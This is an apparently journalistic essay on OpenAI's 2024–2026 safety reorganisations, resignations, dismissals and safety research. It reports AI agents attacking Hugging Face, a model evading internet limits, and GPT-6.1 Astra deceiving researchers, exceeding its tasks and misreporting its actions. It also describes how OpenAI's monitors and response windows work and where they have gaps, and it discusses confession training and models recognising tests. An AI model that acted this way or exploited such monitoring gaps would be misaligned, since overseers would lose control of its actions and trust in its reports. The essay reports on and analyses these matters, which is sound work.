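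TNW reports critics' concern that a safety team inside research has less independence, and so less leverage to delay or block a product. For example, the last round of tests might show that the model sometimes hides what it has done. If safety and research have separate heads, they can disagree in front of the chief executive, who has to choose and will bear some of the blame if he chooses badly. If one person heads both, she can settle the matter herself. She may settle it well, but she is also responsible for getting the model finished, and the chief executive may never learn that anyone objected.

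When OpenAI closed its superalignment team in 2024, Axios noted that Google and Meta had already spread their safety staff across different teams, and that the companies all said safety work was better done throughout the organization than in a silo. Critics answered that a dedicated team is the best way to secure resources and a say in decisions.

Superalignment's history complicates those critics' case. The dedicated team was led by the company's chief scientist and had a public promise of compute, but it couldn't get the chips. Being a separate team evidently gives little protection if the team has to ask other executives for everything it needs. The same history should also worry people who favour integration. OpenAI promised in 2024 that its research teams would take up superalignment's work, but Schulman, whom it chose to lead the research, had left by the end of the summer.

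A company could have both advantages if it put safety researchers on the training teams but gave somebody else the final decision about release. At OpenAI the obvious candidate is Kolter's committee, which is outside the company's management. But the committee can act only on the information it gets, and OpenAI's old board complained in 2023 that it got too little. Glaese's background in alignment is a reason for some optimism, but it is less reassuring about her successors, who will inherit the same conflict between the two responsibilities in her title.

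Weeks after the reorganisation, OpenAI confirmed the attack on Hugging Face. Axios cites a Wired report that the teams responsible for aligning the most powerful models were in the middle of a messy reorganisation at the time. But it would be unfair to blame the new structure for the attack. TNW's *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* (2026) reports that the breakout had gone on for months before anyone caught it, so it started under the old structure and went unnoticed there.

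### Did OpenAI disband its preparedness team?

In August 2026 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had closed its preparedness team at the end of July. The team assessed whether models posed catastrophic risks and designed ways to contain them. An OpenAI spokesperson told TNW on 18 August, "We have not disbanded the Preparedness team."

OpenAI and the newspaper both say that different senior people are now responsible for different risks. The spokesperson named cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and AI's ability to improve itself, and said that the leaders in all these areas reported to Jain, "our head of safety." Dylan Scandinaro, who had run the team since February, stayed at OpenAI to work on self-improving AI. TNW found no sign that anyone had lost a job. The remaining dispute is mostly about whether people who work in different places and report to the same executive are still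 a team.

That's partly a quarrel over a word, but there is a real risk that dangerous abilities can combine. If a model is fairly good at breaking into computers and at modifying AI systems, but neither ability is alarming alone, the cybersecurity lead and the self-improvement lead might each pass it. Together, the two abilities might let the model copy itself to another company's machines and change the copy. A single team that assessed the whole model would be more likely to notice. Under the new arrangement, that job presumably falls to Jain, who also runs all of safety systems.

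Splitting up the safety work has some merit. TNW points out that a central risk team can become a place where people file warnings and nobody acts on them, and that many security organisations have moved their analysts closer to the engineers for this reason.

The first test came almost immediately and went fairly well for OpenAI. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), which OpenAI published the same day as the denial, said that its unreleased Astra model might have reached the "Critical" level for cybersecurity in its Preparedness Framework, the document that sets its thresholds for dangerous capabilities. OpenAI had already slowed the model's development. So someone with enough authority to hold back an important model was still applying the framework after the reorganisation. OpenAI hasn't said who made the decision, and it may have relied on tests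 that the old team designed. A case where the danger was less obvious, or where only one specialist was worried, would be a harder test.

Even TNW has trouble keeping count. Its July article lists superalignment, AGI readiness and mission alignment as the teams OpenAI had broken up. Its August article calls preparedness the third, after superalignment and AGI readiness, and leaves mission alignment out. The four questions give a clearer picture:

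| Team or change | Name survives? | People stay? | Work continues? | Authority and compute? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Superalignment, May 2024 | No | About 25 reassigned; both leaders and many others left | Partly, in other research teams | Never got the promised compute; its successors may have more, but without a public promise |
| AGI readiness, October 2024 | No | Moved to other teams; its leader left | Economic research did; the rest is hard to trace | Advisory only, and shrinking before the end |
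| Mission alignment, February 2026 | No | Seven moved; its leader left in July | Unclear | No known power to block anything |
| Safety systems, July 2026 | Yes | Mostly; its head left | Yes | Now under the head of research and safety, so less independent |
| Preparedness, July 2026 | Disputed | Yes, as far as anyone has reported | Yes, divided by type of risk | Enough to slow Astra; no separate team assesses the whole model |

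## The reasons researchers gave for leaving, and the dismissals

The researchers who explained their resignations from OpenAI between 2024 and 2026 gave different reasons. Jan Leike wanted the company to put more into safety, and Daniel Kokotajlo had stopped trusting its leaders. Miles Brundage wanted to publish freely. Steven Adler feared the race between laboratories, and David Robinson thought that OpenAI's basic way of working had become too dangerous. The closures of safety teams don't by themselves explain why people quit, because OpenAI offered most of the staff on those teams other work.

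One way to test the vibes explanation is to ask what OpenAI could have done to make each researcher stay. If the explanation is right, the answer should usually require Altman to have thought differently about AI.

OpenAI also fired several researchers in 2024 and 2026. They didn't choose to leave, so a mismatch of outlook can't have been their reason, though it might have been part of the company's reason for firing them.

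### What it cost to speak

OpenAI pays its staff partly in equity, which vests (becomes theirs) over several years. On 17 May 2024, the day Leike explained his resignation, the journalist Kelsey Piper reported in Vox that OpenAI had been asking departing employees to sign an agreement never to criticise it or mention that the agreement existed. Anyone who refused to sign, or signed and then broke the agreement, risked losing vested equity.

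Companies often offer departing employees extra severance pay in exchange for silence, and an employee who refuses loses only the extra. OpenAI was threatening to take away pay that people had already earned. Kokotajlo refused to sign when he quit in April 2024, although the equity he expected to lose made up about 85% of his family's net worth. He still had a separate obligation to keep OpenAI's secrets, but he could say what he thought of the company.

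Altman responded to Piper's report within a day, saying that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested equity and never would, and that the provision should not have been in its documents. He said he hadn't known about it and was embarrassed. Piper then reported that in April 2023 Altman had signed incorporation papers giving the company broad power to cancel former employees' equity or stop them selling it. Both accounts could be true if he signed without reading closely. But an employee with a week to decide had no way of knowing that OpenAI would never use the power.

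Later that month, OpenAI told former employees that it would not cancel their vested equity, whether or not they had signed an exit agreement. It also released them from their promises not to criticise the company, unless those promises were mutual, and dropped such promises from its standard exit papers.

The old terms distort the evidence about why people left. Suppose ten safety researchers quit, six because they think the company is reckless and four for better jobs or family reasons. If five of the six critics sign the terms, the public hears only one complaint. Someone judging by public complaints would conclude that safety concerns caused a tenth of the departures, when they caused more than half. So if a researcher left before May 2024 without complaining publicly, that is very weak evidence that they had no complaint.

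There is also a bias in the other direction, because angry resignations are more likely to make the news than ordinary ones. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson worked on AI safety at OpenAI during a two-year leave from his university. He wrote in *Openness on OpenAI* that his leave was due to end in the summer of 2024 anyway, and that he would spend his last months there on such things as watermarking, which marks text so that others can tell an AI wrote it. Anyone counting the safety researchers who left OpenAI that year could easily have included him, even though his leave had simply ended.

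### Resources and trust

Leike wrote that at OpenAI "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products." According to Fortune (2024), he added that he had disagreed with the leadership about the company's "core priorities" for quite some time, until they reached a breaking point. He also said his team had sometimes been "struggling for compute." Lawfare, a site about law and national security, discusses this complaint.

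OpenAI could have fixed the superalignment team's compute shortage by providing the chips it had promised, but that might not have kept Leike. His complaint about priorities covered the whole company, which could still have released products before it understood them even if the team had plenty of chips.

That complaint is the closest Leike's posts come to a clash of outlook. Axios' *OpenAI forced to give safety reassurances as top leaders exit* (2024) reported that Altman and Brockman, in a joint reply, rejected the charge that OpenAI was rushing. They didn't defend putting products ahead of safety. They wrote that they weren't sure when more capable models would reach the company's safety bar, and that "it's ok if that pushes out release timelines." If everyone meant what they wrote, the two sides agreed about what OpenAI should do but disagreed about whether it was doing it.

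Kokotajlo, a governance researcher who had joined in 2022, said he quit because he had lost confidence that OpenAI would "behave responsibly around the time of AGI." He told The New York Times in June 2024 that he had urged Altman in 2023 to "pivot to safety." He said Altman had seemed to agree, but nothing much changed.

By Kokotajlo's account, Altman sounded worried too, but Kokotajlo came to doubt that this worry would affect what the company did. This is almost the opposite of what the vibes explanation predicts. Altman could answer that OpenAI did change course when it announced the superalignment team in July 2023, but that answer is weaker because the team didn't receive the compute it was promised.

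Kokotajlo told Fortune he thought the departures were "just people sort of individually giving up." The magazine linked them to OpenAI's growing commercial focus and noted that the company had recently hired a chief financial officer and a chief product officer. Any company with hundreds of millions of users needs both, so the appointments are weak evidence that OpenAI was neglecting safety. But "giving up" better describes people who had tried to change something and failed than people who had never shared the company's outlook.

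### Independence and the race

Brundage left mostly because he thought he could do more elsewhere. He wrote that AI was unlikely to be as safe and beneficial as possible without a concerted effort, and added, "I think I can be more effective externally," according to PC Gamer's *Shifting corporate priorities, Superalignment, and safeguarding humanity*. OpenAI had become so prominent, and checked its publications from so many angles, that he found it hard to publish on everything he thought important. He also thought it was hard to be impartial about an organisation while working for it.

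OpenAI could have loosened its reviews. Kokotajlo told Fortune that people at the company who tried to publish research on the risks of AGI faced a chilling effect, so Brundage probably wasn't being oversensitive. But OpenAI couldn't have fixed his second problem, because under any chief executive an employee looks partisan when he criticises rival laboratories and even more so when he praises his own.

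Some readers suspected that Brundage was hiding a stronger complaint. He wrote that he had already told OpenAI's executives and board a fair amount about what the company needed to do, and one commentator inferred that they hadn't listened. That may be true, but after six years of giving advice, Brundage may also have said most of what he had to say.

Rosie Campbell, a policy researcher who resigned soon after Brundage, gave his departure and the end of the AGI readiness team as specific reasons for leaving, according to PC Gamer. In her farewell message, she also wrote that she had been unsettled by some of the past year's changes and by the loss of so many people who had shaped the company's culture.

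Her case shows how a long list of departures can make it look as if many people independently reached the same verdict on Altman. One respected researcher might leave for reasons of his own, and three colleagues might then follow because their work or their friends have gone.

Steven Adler left OpenAI in November 2024 after four years of working on safety there. He announced his departure the following January, writing that he was "pretty terrified by the pace of AI development." He said that no laboratory had a solution to alignment, and that the faster they raced, the less likely anyone was to find one in time. Fortune (2025) presented this as a warning that the laboratories were taking a risky gamble with humanity, and mentioned OpenAI's earlier disputes over safety.

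Adler sounds more like a traditional safety researcher than Leike or Brundage does, since he thought the solution needed to come before the most powerful systems. But he was writing about every laboratory, and he pointed out that even if one wanted to develop AGI responsibly, others could cut corners to catch up. Altman described the same problem to Theo Von six months later and concluded that OpenAI had to keep moving fast. They disagreed about what to do in a race, but replacing Altman would not have ended the race. Adler also didn't explicitly say that fear had made him quit. He reported that he had left and then that he was terrified, and readers connected the two.

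Some exits that the press grouped with these had little to do with AGI. Zoë Hitzig, a research scientist, resigned in February 2026 over OpenAI's plan to put ads in ChatGPT. According to Tech Brew (2026), she argued that users had trusted the chatbot with an unprecedented "archive of human candor," and she compared OpenAI's path to Facebook's. CNN (2026) reported that she also warned that ChatGPT could manipulate users.

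Two days before Hitzig's essay appeared, Mrinank Sharma, a senior safety researcher, resigned from Anthropic, which Altman does not run. Tech Brew reported that Sharma's resignation letter described constant "pressures to set aside what matters most."

Gizmodo joked in July 2026 that a head of safety at OpenAI is "pretty much always leaving." Its list includes Andrea Vallone, who left about a year after Brundage. She had led safety research related to mental health, which aimed to protect ChatGPT's current users. CNN notes that Silicon Valley has high turnover. It is unclear whether safety researchers leave OpenAI unusually often, because no comparison with its other researchers is available.

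### David Robinson and the case against trial and error

David Robinson led transparency work on OpenAI's safety team, which meant telling the public how safe the company's models were. According to the Chinese technology outlet 爱范儿's *OpenAI元老的一封离职信，揭开了奥特曼最不想承认的真相* (2026), he oversaw the safety reports for 12 frontier model launches. He also led the drafting of the current Preparedness Framework. His work therefore covered both what the company said it would do before a launch and what it reported having done, so he was well placed to notice if the process was inadequate.

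He resigned after three and a half years, which he said made him "among the longest-tenured employees at the company," and explained why in an essay in The Atlantic on 3 October 2026. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Safety Employee Resigns, Saying the Company's 'Culture Is Broken'* (2026) reproduces long passages that TechCrunch had quoted.

Robinson criticized iterative deployment. He accepted that finding faults and then strengthening safeguards had worked well for OpenAI. But he argued that the method "guarantees periodic failures," and warned that "the scale of those failures is growing" as AI becomes more capable.

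The first half of this is nearly true by definition, since a company that learns from failures has to have some. The danger is in the second half, because a company can get steadily better at preventing failures and still do more harm each year. Suppose OpenAI's agents cause eight serious failures in one year, four in the next and two in the year after that. If each failure does ten times as much damage as one from the year before, total damage rises from 8 units to 40 to 200, a 25-fold increase, even though the safety team has halved the number of failures twice.

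These figures are invented, and in reality damage might grow more slowly or failures fall faster. But Robinson had recent examples. OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face that summer. The company then strengthened its controls, but they failed again. By its own account, which 爱范儿 summarises, a model in training got around limits on its internet access, and the monitoring system alerted staff but didn't shut the model down automatically as intended. Robinson concluded that a setting with failures like these is "no place to grow artificial minds" that might be cleverer than people. The News International's *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits* (2026) adds that he asked readers to imagine autonomous agents that never sleep and behave like ransomware gangs, locking up hospitals.

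Robinson also quoted Paul Christiano, a former OpenAI alignment researcher who had joined the company's board a few weeks earlier. Christiano had warned that the rapid acceleration of AI carries a real risk of catastrophic and irreversible loss of control in the very near future. If so, Robinson argued, trial and error should end, because there may be no next version in which to correct a mistake.

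#### Nuclear plants and airports

Robinson wanted AI companies to operate "like nuclear-power plants or busy airports, with layers of redundancy" and slow, careful planning, so that an ordinary human error couldn't lead to disaster. He wrote that he had never met anyone at OpenAI who had worked on keeping aircraft safe or stopping reactors from melting down. *OpenAI safety staffer quits, urges nuclear-style safeguards* (Constantin, 2026) quotes him as writing, "AI companies don't know how – but other people do."

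William Saunders quit the superalignment team in 2024. Futurism's *Safety Theater* reports that he had hoped OpenAI would run more like NASA's Apollo programme, which had enough redundancy to cope when something went badly wrong, as it did on Apollo 13.

Redundancy can greatly reduce risk. If three safeguards each miss one dangerous action in 100, and they fail independently, all three will miss the same action only once in a million (0.01³). But if a model can tell when it is being observed and behaves well only then, it may get past all three for the same reason. The failures would then not be independent, and the real figure could be closer to one in 100. In the incident that followed the Hugging Face attack, the alarm worked but the automatic shutdown behind it didn't, and a nuclear plant engineer would probably have insisted on testing both.

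Aviation is a slightly awkward example for Robinson, because it became safe largely through trial and error. Investigators studied each crash, and manufacturers and regulators made changes in response. He could reply that a crash, though terrible, leaves the industry able to learn from it. Nuclear power suits his argument better, since operators have to prevent even the first meltdown at a plant. But nuclear engineers know in detail how a reactor works and can calculate what happens when a pump fails, which nobody can yet do for a large AI model.

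Robinson seems to have seen the problem, because he asked for both better engineering and a new science of alignment before anyone builds markedly stronger models. In his view, the field doesn't have a complete definition of alignment, its measures of how well AI systems match human values are "coarse," and models may already be clever enough to recognise a test and disguise their behaviour. Hiring people from airlines and power stations would help soonest with mundane mistakes, such as a badly configured network or an untested alarm, but would do much less about a model that hides its aims.

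Robinson thought the underlying problem was cultural, and that specific rules and new laws wouldn't solve it. According to 爱范儿, he argued that Silicon Valley owes its success to enormous confidence, while dangerous technology calls for humility. He objected to enthusiasts who describe as good a future in which machines see New York or Chicago the way people see an anthill, which a builder can flatten without any ill will toward the ants. He didn't want his children to live in that future.

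#### OpenAI's reply and the attacks on Robinson's motives

OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri replied that the company was making sure its models didn't become more capable than it could safely manage, and that "we pause training or hold back models when we need to slow down." He said it was also strengthening security in research and testing environments, working more with outside evaluators, and improving monitoring to catch worrying behaviour earlier in training.

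A list of improvements made after a failure is more or less what Robinson was complaining about. The point about holding models back is a better answer. OpenAI had done so that week, when it cancelled the launch of GPT-6.1 Astra after the model failed the company's own safety tests. The News International reports that OpenAI had also stopped training its most advanced models and notified more than 100 institutions about rogue agents. A company that cared only about the next launch wouldn't have done this, but OpenAI was also reacting to a summer of failures. A decision to hold back a model also depends on safety tests, and Robinson warned that a clever enough model might recognise that it is being tested.

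Many readers attacked Robinson's motives. According to 爱范儿, commenters on the forum Hacker News complained that such resignation essays now appeared every couple of weeks, and that the writers found their consciences only after they had made their money. Elsewhere, one reader proposed that anyone who quits an AI company on moral grounds should have to disclose how much equity they hold and how much they have sold. Robinson admitted to hiring a PR firm but wrote that "the decision to speak out is mine alone."

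Disclosure would be useful, but if Robinson still owned OpenAI shares, he had a financial reason to keep quiet about a broken culture. His defenders replied that people without money can't afford to speak, and that having money doesn't make what someone says untrue. The exit agreements illustrate the first point well.

Robinson said he didn't stay and push for change because he and his colleagues "were so busy sprinting" that they seldom had time even to consider big changes. He concluded that much of the pressure for safety would have to come from outside the company. His complaint is less dramatic than Kokotajlo's because it doesn't depend on anyone being dishonest. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Employee Quits With Call for Nuclear-Level Safeguards* (2026) quotes Robinson as calling his former colleagues smart, hard-working people who "try to make good choices."

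Robinson comes closer than any of the others to rejecting Altman's method, but he disagrees with Altman on a narrow point. At TED in 2025, Altman defended iterative deployment as a way to learn "while the stakes are relatively low." Robinson argues that the stakes are no longer low, and someone who fully accepted Altman's reasoning could agree. He also blamed a culture that extends well beyond Altman. Сизов (2026) observes in *Співробітник служби безпеки OpenAI звільняється, стверджуючи, що культура компанії «порушена»* that much of the reporting on OpenAI has been about how Altman lost former colleagues' trust, while Robinson's essay suggests that the company's problems are those of Silicon Valley in general.

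### The three dismissals of October 2026

Two days before Robinson's essay appeared, The Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had fired three safety researchers, Jasmine Wang, Tomek Korbak and Mikita Balesni. OpenAI said its investigation had confirmed that the three mishandled sensitive information, outside its established procedures, and so damaged the trust its work required. Tech Times UK's *OpenAI Fires Three Researchers Over Alleged Sharing of Sensitive Information* (2026) relayed reports that some of the information might have gone to an outside AI safety organisation.

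According to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Fired Safety Researchers Deny Misconduct* (2026), the researchers denied misconduct in an open letter on 8 October to OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee and two of its advisory bodies. They wrote that talk about the dismissals, inside and outside the company, had made former colleagues "afraid to speak and operate" in ways that had been integral to working there until the week before. They also urged OpenAI to preserve people's ability to monitor its most advanced models and to keep its promise to let outside safety monitors into the company.

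*OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (Chan, 2026) gives more detail from two of them. Korbak said OpenAI told him it was firing him for how he had communicated with METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. OpenAI had brought METR in to investigate the Hugging Face attack, and Korbak said that talking to METR was his job. Balesni had been working with other companies on commitments to keep AI systems monitorable. According to the letter, he took care to remove sensitive details from materials before sharing them. He wrote that he believed OpenAI had fired all three "for prioritizing safety over the near-term interests of OpenAI as a corporation."

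OpenAI answered on 9 October that the three had committed a "significant breach of trust" and violated clear policies. It said the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out," but it didn't say what information they had mishandled.

These accounts contradict each other less than they seem to. Suppose a researcher tells an evaluator about a flaw in the company's monitoring without getting approval, because she thinks the evaluator needs to know that day. The company can truthfully say it fired her for breaking a rule, and she can truthfully say she put safety ahead of its interests. Deciding who behaved badly would require knowing what the information was, whether the rule was clear and whether OpenAI had let other people break it. Joshua Achiam, who had left the company that summer, said publicly that the type of information was crucial to whether OpenAI could justify such a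 drastic step.

OpenAI has a good reason to control what its staff tell evaluators. Someone investigating a break-in learns how the company's defences work, and the same details could help the next attacker. But outside evaluation is only useful if employees will tell evaluators things that embarrass the company.

The researchers' warning about fear among their colleagues may be right even if OpenAI fired them fairly. People still at the company know that three colleagues lost their jobs over sensitive information, and that one of them blames his conversations with METR, an approved evaluator. If they don't know exactly what he did wrong, the safest course is to have a lawyer check anything before they share it with METR. OpenAI could reduce this caution by explaining the rule more precisely, without revealing the secret.

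#### Aschenbrenner and the earlier dispute

In April 2024, OpenAI fired Leopold Aschenbrenner, a researcher on the superalignment team, for allegedly leaking information. That June, he told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that the supposed leak was a document about preparing for AGI, which he had sent to three outside researchers for comments after removing anything sensitive. He said that when he asked what was confidential in it, OpenAI pointed to a line about planning for AGI by 2027 or 2028.

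Aschenbrenner thought the real reason for his firing was a memo he had given some board members after a security incident. It argued that OpenAI's protection against foreign spies was badly inadequate. He said the company told him the memo was why it had fired him instead of giving him a warning. OpenAI denied that the concerns he raised had led to his dismissal and disputed his description of its security.

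The two disputes are similar. Both times the researchers said that sharing safety work with outsiders was normal and that they had removed the sensitive parts, and OpenAI replied that they had broken its rules and that safety concerns weren't the reason for the dismissals. If Korbak's account is right, the case against him looks harder to make, because OpenAI had chosen METR, whereas Aschenbrenner chose his own readers. Two cases in two and a half years don't prove retaliation, but they suggest that OpenAI's safety researchers and its management disagreed about what staff could share, and that OpenAI hadn't settled the matter after the first case.

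The vibes explanation doesn't fit these cases well, because all three researchers could have gotten into trouble without disagreeing with Altman about iterative deployment. Aschenbrenner expected AGI within a few years and wanted OpenAI to guard its secrets more tightly. Korbak and Balesni were helping outsiders examine its systems.

OpenAI's dismissal of Ryan Beiermeister, a senior safety executive, had still less to do with traditional AI safety. According to the radio station KFGO's summary of a February 2026 Wall Street Journal report, the company fired her after she opposed plans to let ChatGPT produce erotica. OpenAI said it fired her for sex discrimination against a male colleague, an allegation she called "absolutely false." Even if OpenAI fired her for opposing the plans, the dispute was about what a chatbot should offer its customers, and someone with no fear of superintelligence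 could have taken her side.

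## The safety work OpenAI still does

Altman named no safety projects when The New Yorker pressed him for specifics, but roon, who works on OpenAI's alignment team, did soon afterwards. In an exchange that thezvi reproduces, a reader asked roon whether anyone there spent much of their time on what most people would call existential safety. roon replied that they did, "no more or less than the original superalignment team," and pointed to the work on deception, confessions and written reasoning.

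roon gave no figures to support the claim that the alignment programme is among the company's largest and richest in compute, so outsiders have to take it partly on trust. But if it's even roughly true, Altman's remark can't mean that OpenAI had stopped doing safety research.

### Confessions and monitoring

Researchers use confessions to detect misbehaviour that nobody saw. Suppose someone asks an AI agent to repair a program and then run all 500 tests. The agent runs 40, which pass, and reports that everything works. If the grader sees only the report, training will reward the false claim, and the next version of the agent will probably make more such claims.

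A researcher can instead ask the agent for a separate statement of what it did, and grade that statement only on accuracy. Admitting to the 460 skipped tests then doesn't lower the agent's reward, so training no longer favours hiding them.

But researchers can reward an honest confession only if they know what the agent did. They can easily count tests, but it would be much harder to check whether an agent had slanted its research advice to make itself harder to replace. Training might therefore produce an agent that is honest only about things people can check.

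In August 2026 OpenAI said it was training its most capable models to be more honest about their actions and limitations, and was doing so across more stages of reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and is rewarded for doing well.

Monitoring is meant to catch misbehaviour as it happens. In the system OpenAI described that month, detectors inspect the activity inside a model's network for every token, or fragment of text, it produces. They pass anything suspicious to more powerful automated investigators, which examine the model's actions and any reasoning it has written down. OpenAI aims to alert staff within 30 minutes of a flag. For the most serious flags, staff then have another 30 minutes to establish that the alarm was false. If they can't, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity.

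An hour is a fast response for a company, but an agent that takes one action every ten seconds could take 360 in that time. The system is therefore better at stopping an agent that misbehaves for hours than one that can do its damage in a minute. In November OpenAI announced Control Room, which its *Safety* news page calls a new way to "track and stop AI workloads," so it was evidently still working on this part of the problem.

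OpenAI estimates that monitoring uses about 20% as much computing power as running the monitored models. If the company had 50,000 chips running agents, it would need about 10,000 more to monitor them. OpenAI also promised its superalignment team a 20% share of compute in 2023, but that was for research on an unsolved problem rather than for operating a safeguard.

OpenAI admitted that it had not previously monitored every training run in which models used tools. It now requires monitoring of all reinforcement learning and evaluations that involve tools for any model at least as capable as Sol, which is in the tier below its flagship, Astra. In October the outside evaluator METR reported gaps in the company's monitoring of its internal agents.

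A deeper problem is that models' written reasoning may become less useful to read. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, wrote that "our ability to rely on CoT [chain-of-thought] monitoring is progressively diminishing," according to TechRepublic's *OpenAI Scientist Urges Safety Limits as AI Research Accelerates*. OpenAI's tests suggested that models were getting better at manipulating their reasoning and could do more without writing it out, which makes them harder to check.

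Part of the system is still useful despite this, because the first detectors look inside the network and don't need the model to write anything. But supervising written reasoning was one of roon's three examples, and OpenAI's chief scientist expects it to become less reliable as models improve.

### Would it work on a superintelligence?

thezvi, who thinks this work mostly improves present and near-future models, also wrote that OpenAI isn't seriously pursuing any viable strategy for aligning a superintelligence.

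thezvi thought much the same before anyone left the superalignment team. In July 2023, in *OpenAI Launches Superalignment Taskforce*, he called the new team "a real and meaningful commitment of serious firepower" but said he was deeply sceptical of its plan, because he didn't see how it made the hard parts of the problem easier. So his objection is poor evidence that OpenAI's alignment research got worse after 2023. He and roon nearly agree on that point, since roon says that anyone who rejects today's projects would have rejected superalignment's, as thezvi did.

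Someone might doubt that methods such as confession training will scale. People can train a model to confess honestly when they can find out what it did. But a superintelligence might do research that nobody can follow. People would then most need honest confessions, but they couldn't tell a true confession from a false one.

OpenAI's best answer is its plan to have AI systems help check their successors. This might work, or each step might introduce small errors that compound. thezvi faults OpenAI for not pursuing a viable strategy, but that is a serious charge only if a viable strategy exists, and he doesn't describe one in this exchange.

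He also argues that OpenAI spends less on alignment than would be wise even for a company that cared only about money, a criticism that doesn't depend on superintelligence. The events of that summer gave this some support. OpenAI's agents misbehaved badly enough that the company had to halt valuable training for weeks, and earlier spending on alignment and monitoring might have been cheaper, though this judgment is partly hindsight.

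OpenAI could easily settle some of the dispute by publishing how many people work on alignment and what share of its compute they use, with the running cost of monitoring listed separately. Those figures would show whether roon is right about the size of the programme.

Finding out whether the research can work on much stronger models would be harder. One useful experiment would extend a test in the original superalignment plan. One group at OpenAI would secretly train ten models to have a hidden bad goal, mix them with ten normal ones, and ask the alignment team to identify the bad ones. OpenAI could then repeat this with each new generation of models. If the team found nine of the ten bad models in the first generation, nine in the second and eight in the third, without wrongly flagging many normal ones, that would support roon. If it found nine, then six, then two, thezvi would be right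 to worry.

Even excellent results wouldn't completely settle the question, because people would have planted the hidden goals, and the test would cover only the kinds of deception that people can think of. Pachocki's warning about written reasoning is rough evidence of this kind about one method, and it supports thezvi's view.

### What the summer of 2026 cost OpenAI

Statements about safety are easy to make, so critics of the "vibes" remark had good reason to ask for something else. Later in 2026, OpenAI made several decisions that meant giving up time and computing power.

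On 20 July, after discovering that agents had compromised its research infrastructure, OpenAI shut down a service it used for training and brought it back with restrictions. It paused reinforcement learning on its newest models for two weeks. As of 18 August, its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold while it trained smaller models to check their behaviour and gather more evidence that they were aligned. Heath (2026), in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training*, reported that the company was also moving resources towards safety. Altman said much the same, as quoted by thezvi: "We’ve shifted a lot of compute, not just to alignment research," but also to monitoring.

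On 7 August, OpenAI decided that Astra might have critical cybersecurity capabilities, which meant moving it to more secure computing environments. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s chief scientist says no lab should keep scaling at maximum speed* reports that in the following week, the company's allocation of chips to Astra-class models fell by 59.2%, while its allocation to other models rose by 17.2%.

The effect on OpenAI's total computing depends on what share of the chips the Astra-class models started with. Assuming both percentages are changes from the week before, the total would have stayed the same if those models started with about 22.5% of the chips, and fallen by 21% if they started with half. The Next Web concludes that OpenAI moved the compute rather than stopping it. In either case, OpenAI carried on with its other models, so it slowed its most dangerous project a great deal and the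 company as a whole much less.

The July shutdown is little evidence of Altman's attitude to safety, because almost any company would shut down a service after its own software had used it to break into things. The hold on the largest training run is better evidence, because OpenAI could have secured its computers and then gone ahead, but it decided to wait for evidence about the model's behaviour as well. This is fairly close to what traditional safety researchers have asked for, since it means checking alignment before making a system more capable.

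thezvi agreed that the halt was important but was less generous about the reasons. His best guess was that OpenAI had been leaning harder on reinforcement learning to train agents for longer tasks, and that this had produced so much visible misalignment that the company could no longer pretend not to notice. If he's right, OpenAI was slow to act but did act once the evidence was in front of it. That is how iterative deployment is supposed to work.

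OpenAI then tried to turn some of these decisions into rules. On 16 September it published *Our framework for reporting model misalignment*, together with six reports of unexpected or concerning behaviour it had seen in its models over the previous six months. The framework is voluntary, so OpenAI could drop it. But publishing its models' failures gives critics material they wouldn't otherwise have, and makes it harder for OpenAI to claim later that nothing was wrong.

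Twelve days later, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argued that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. Ideally this would be a safety case, as used in other safety-critical industries. A safety case is a full written argument, backed by evidence, that a system's risks are acceptable. For example, a developer might have to show that a model can't reach the internet from its training environment, explain how it tested this, and say who would stop the run if the test was wrong.

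This is close to what David Robinson asked for in The Atlantic five days later, and OpenAI made the same comparison with aviation and nuclear power. But it called safety cases an "aspirational north star" and said that AI's unpredictability would make it hard to match the rigour of those industries. It was still working on a framework to turn the guidelines into a code of practice. The document describes what OpenAI hopes to do, so it doesn't address Robinson's complaint about how the company worked in practice.

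### The cancelled launch of GPT-6.1 Astra

On 28 September, the day the safety-case guidelines came out, OpenAI confirmed that it would not release its newest model, GPT-6.1 Astra. The company said the model "didn’t quite meet the bar" for safety, according to Ray (2026), *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*.

OpenAI had planned to launch GPT-6.1 Astra in October. Gangwar (2026), in *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps*, summarises a Wall Street Journal report that the model was expected to be much better than GPT-6 Astra at handling tasks without human help. In internal testing, however, it failed to follow instructions, tried to deceive researchers and went beyond its assigned tasks.

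Kanchwala reports in *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'* that Saachi Jain, then OpenAI's interim head of safety systems, said the model had done worse than its predecessor on two evaluations. One tested whether it did only what its users had authorised, and the other whether it accurately reported what it had done. Either fault is bad in an agent that works alone, and together they are worse. A user can object if an agent says it opened somebody's email without permission, but may never find out if the agent leaves this out of its report.

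The decision is some of the best evidence that OpenAI still takes alignment seriously. The model was nearly ready and better at something customers would pay for, but OpenAI withheld it because it showed misaligned behaviour in tests, before any customer had been harmed. The decision also eases the worry that the July reorganisation would make it harder for safety staff to stop a product, since OpenAI stopped its most important one on safety grounds within three months. It is unclear who made the decision or whether anyone senior argued against it.

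But the decision was a smaller sacrifice than the headlines suggest. OpenAI had launched GPT-6 Astra only that month, so it still had a new flagship to sell. It published a safety report for another model in the same series, GPT-6.1 Terra, on 26 October, and released GPT-6.2 Astra in November. So OpenAI stayed in the race and gave up perhaps a month or two at the frontier, though even that is worth a lot of money when the race is so fast.

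Commercial motives could also explain much of it. Businesses don't want an agent that opens the wrong files and then lies about it, so a company with no interest in existential safety might have held the model back too. We would learn more about OpenAI's attitude to existential safety if the company withheld a model that customers would love, because the model might be dangerous in some way they would never notice.

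Jain compared the model with its predecessor, which is a sensible test for a product but might not be strict enough over time. A model that deceives users as often as the last one did would pass, but it could do more harm if people trusted it with more important tasks. Robinson gave a similar warning about the growing scale of failures. OpenAI may also have absolute limits. If it doesn't, its models could keep passing this test while becoming steadily more dangerous.

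### Paul Christiano returns

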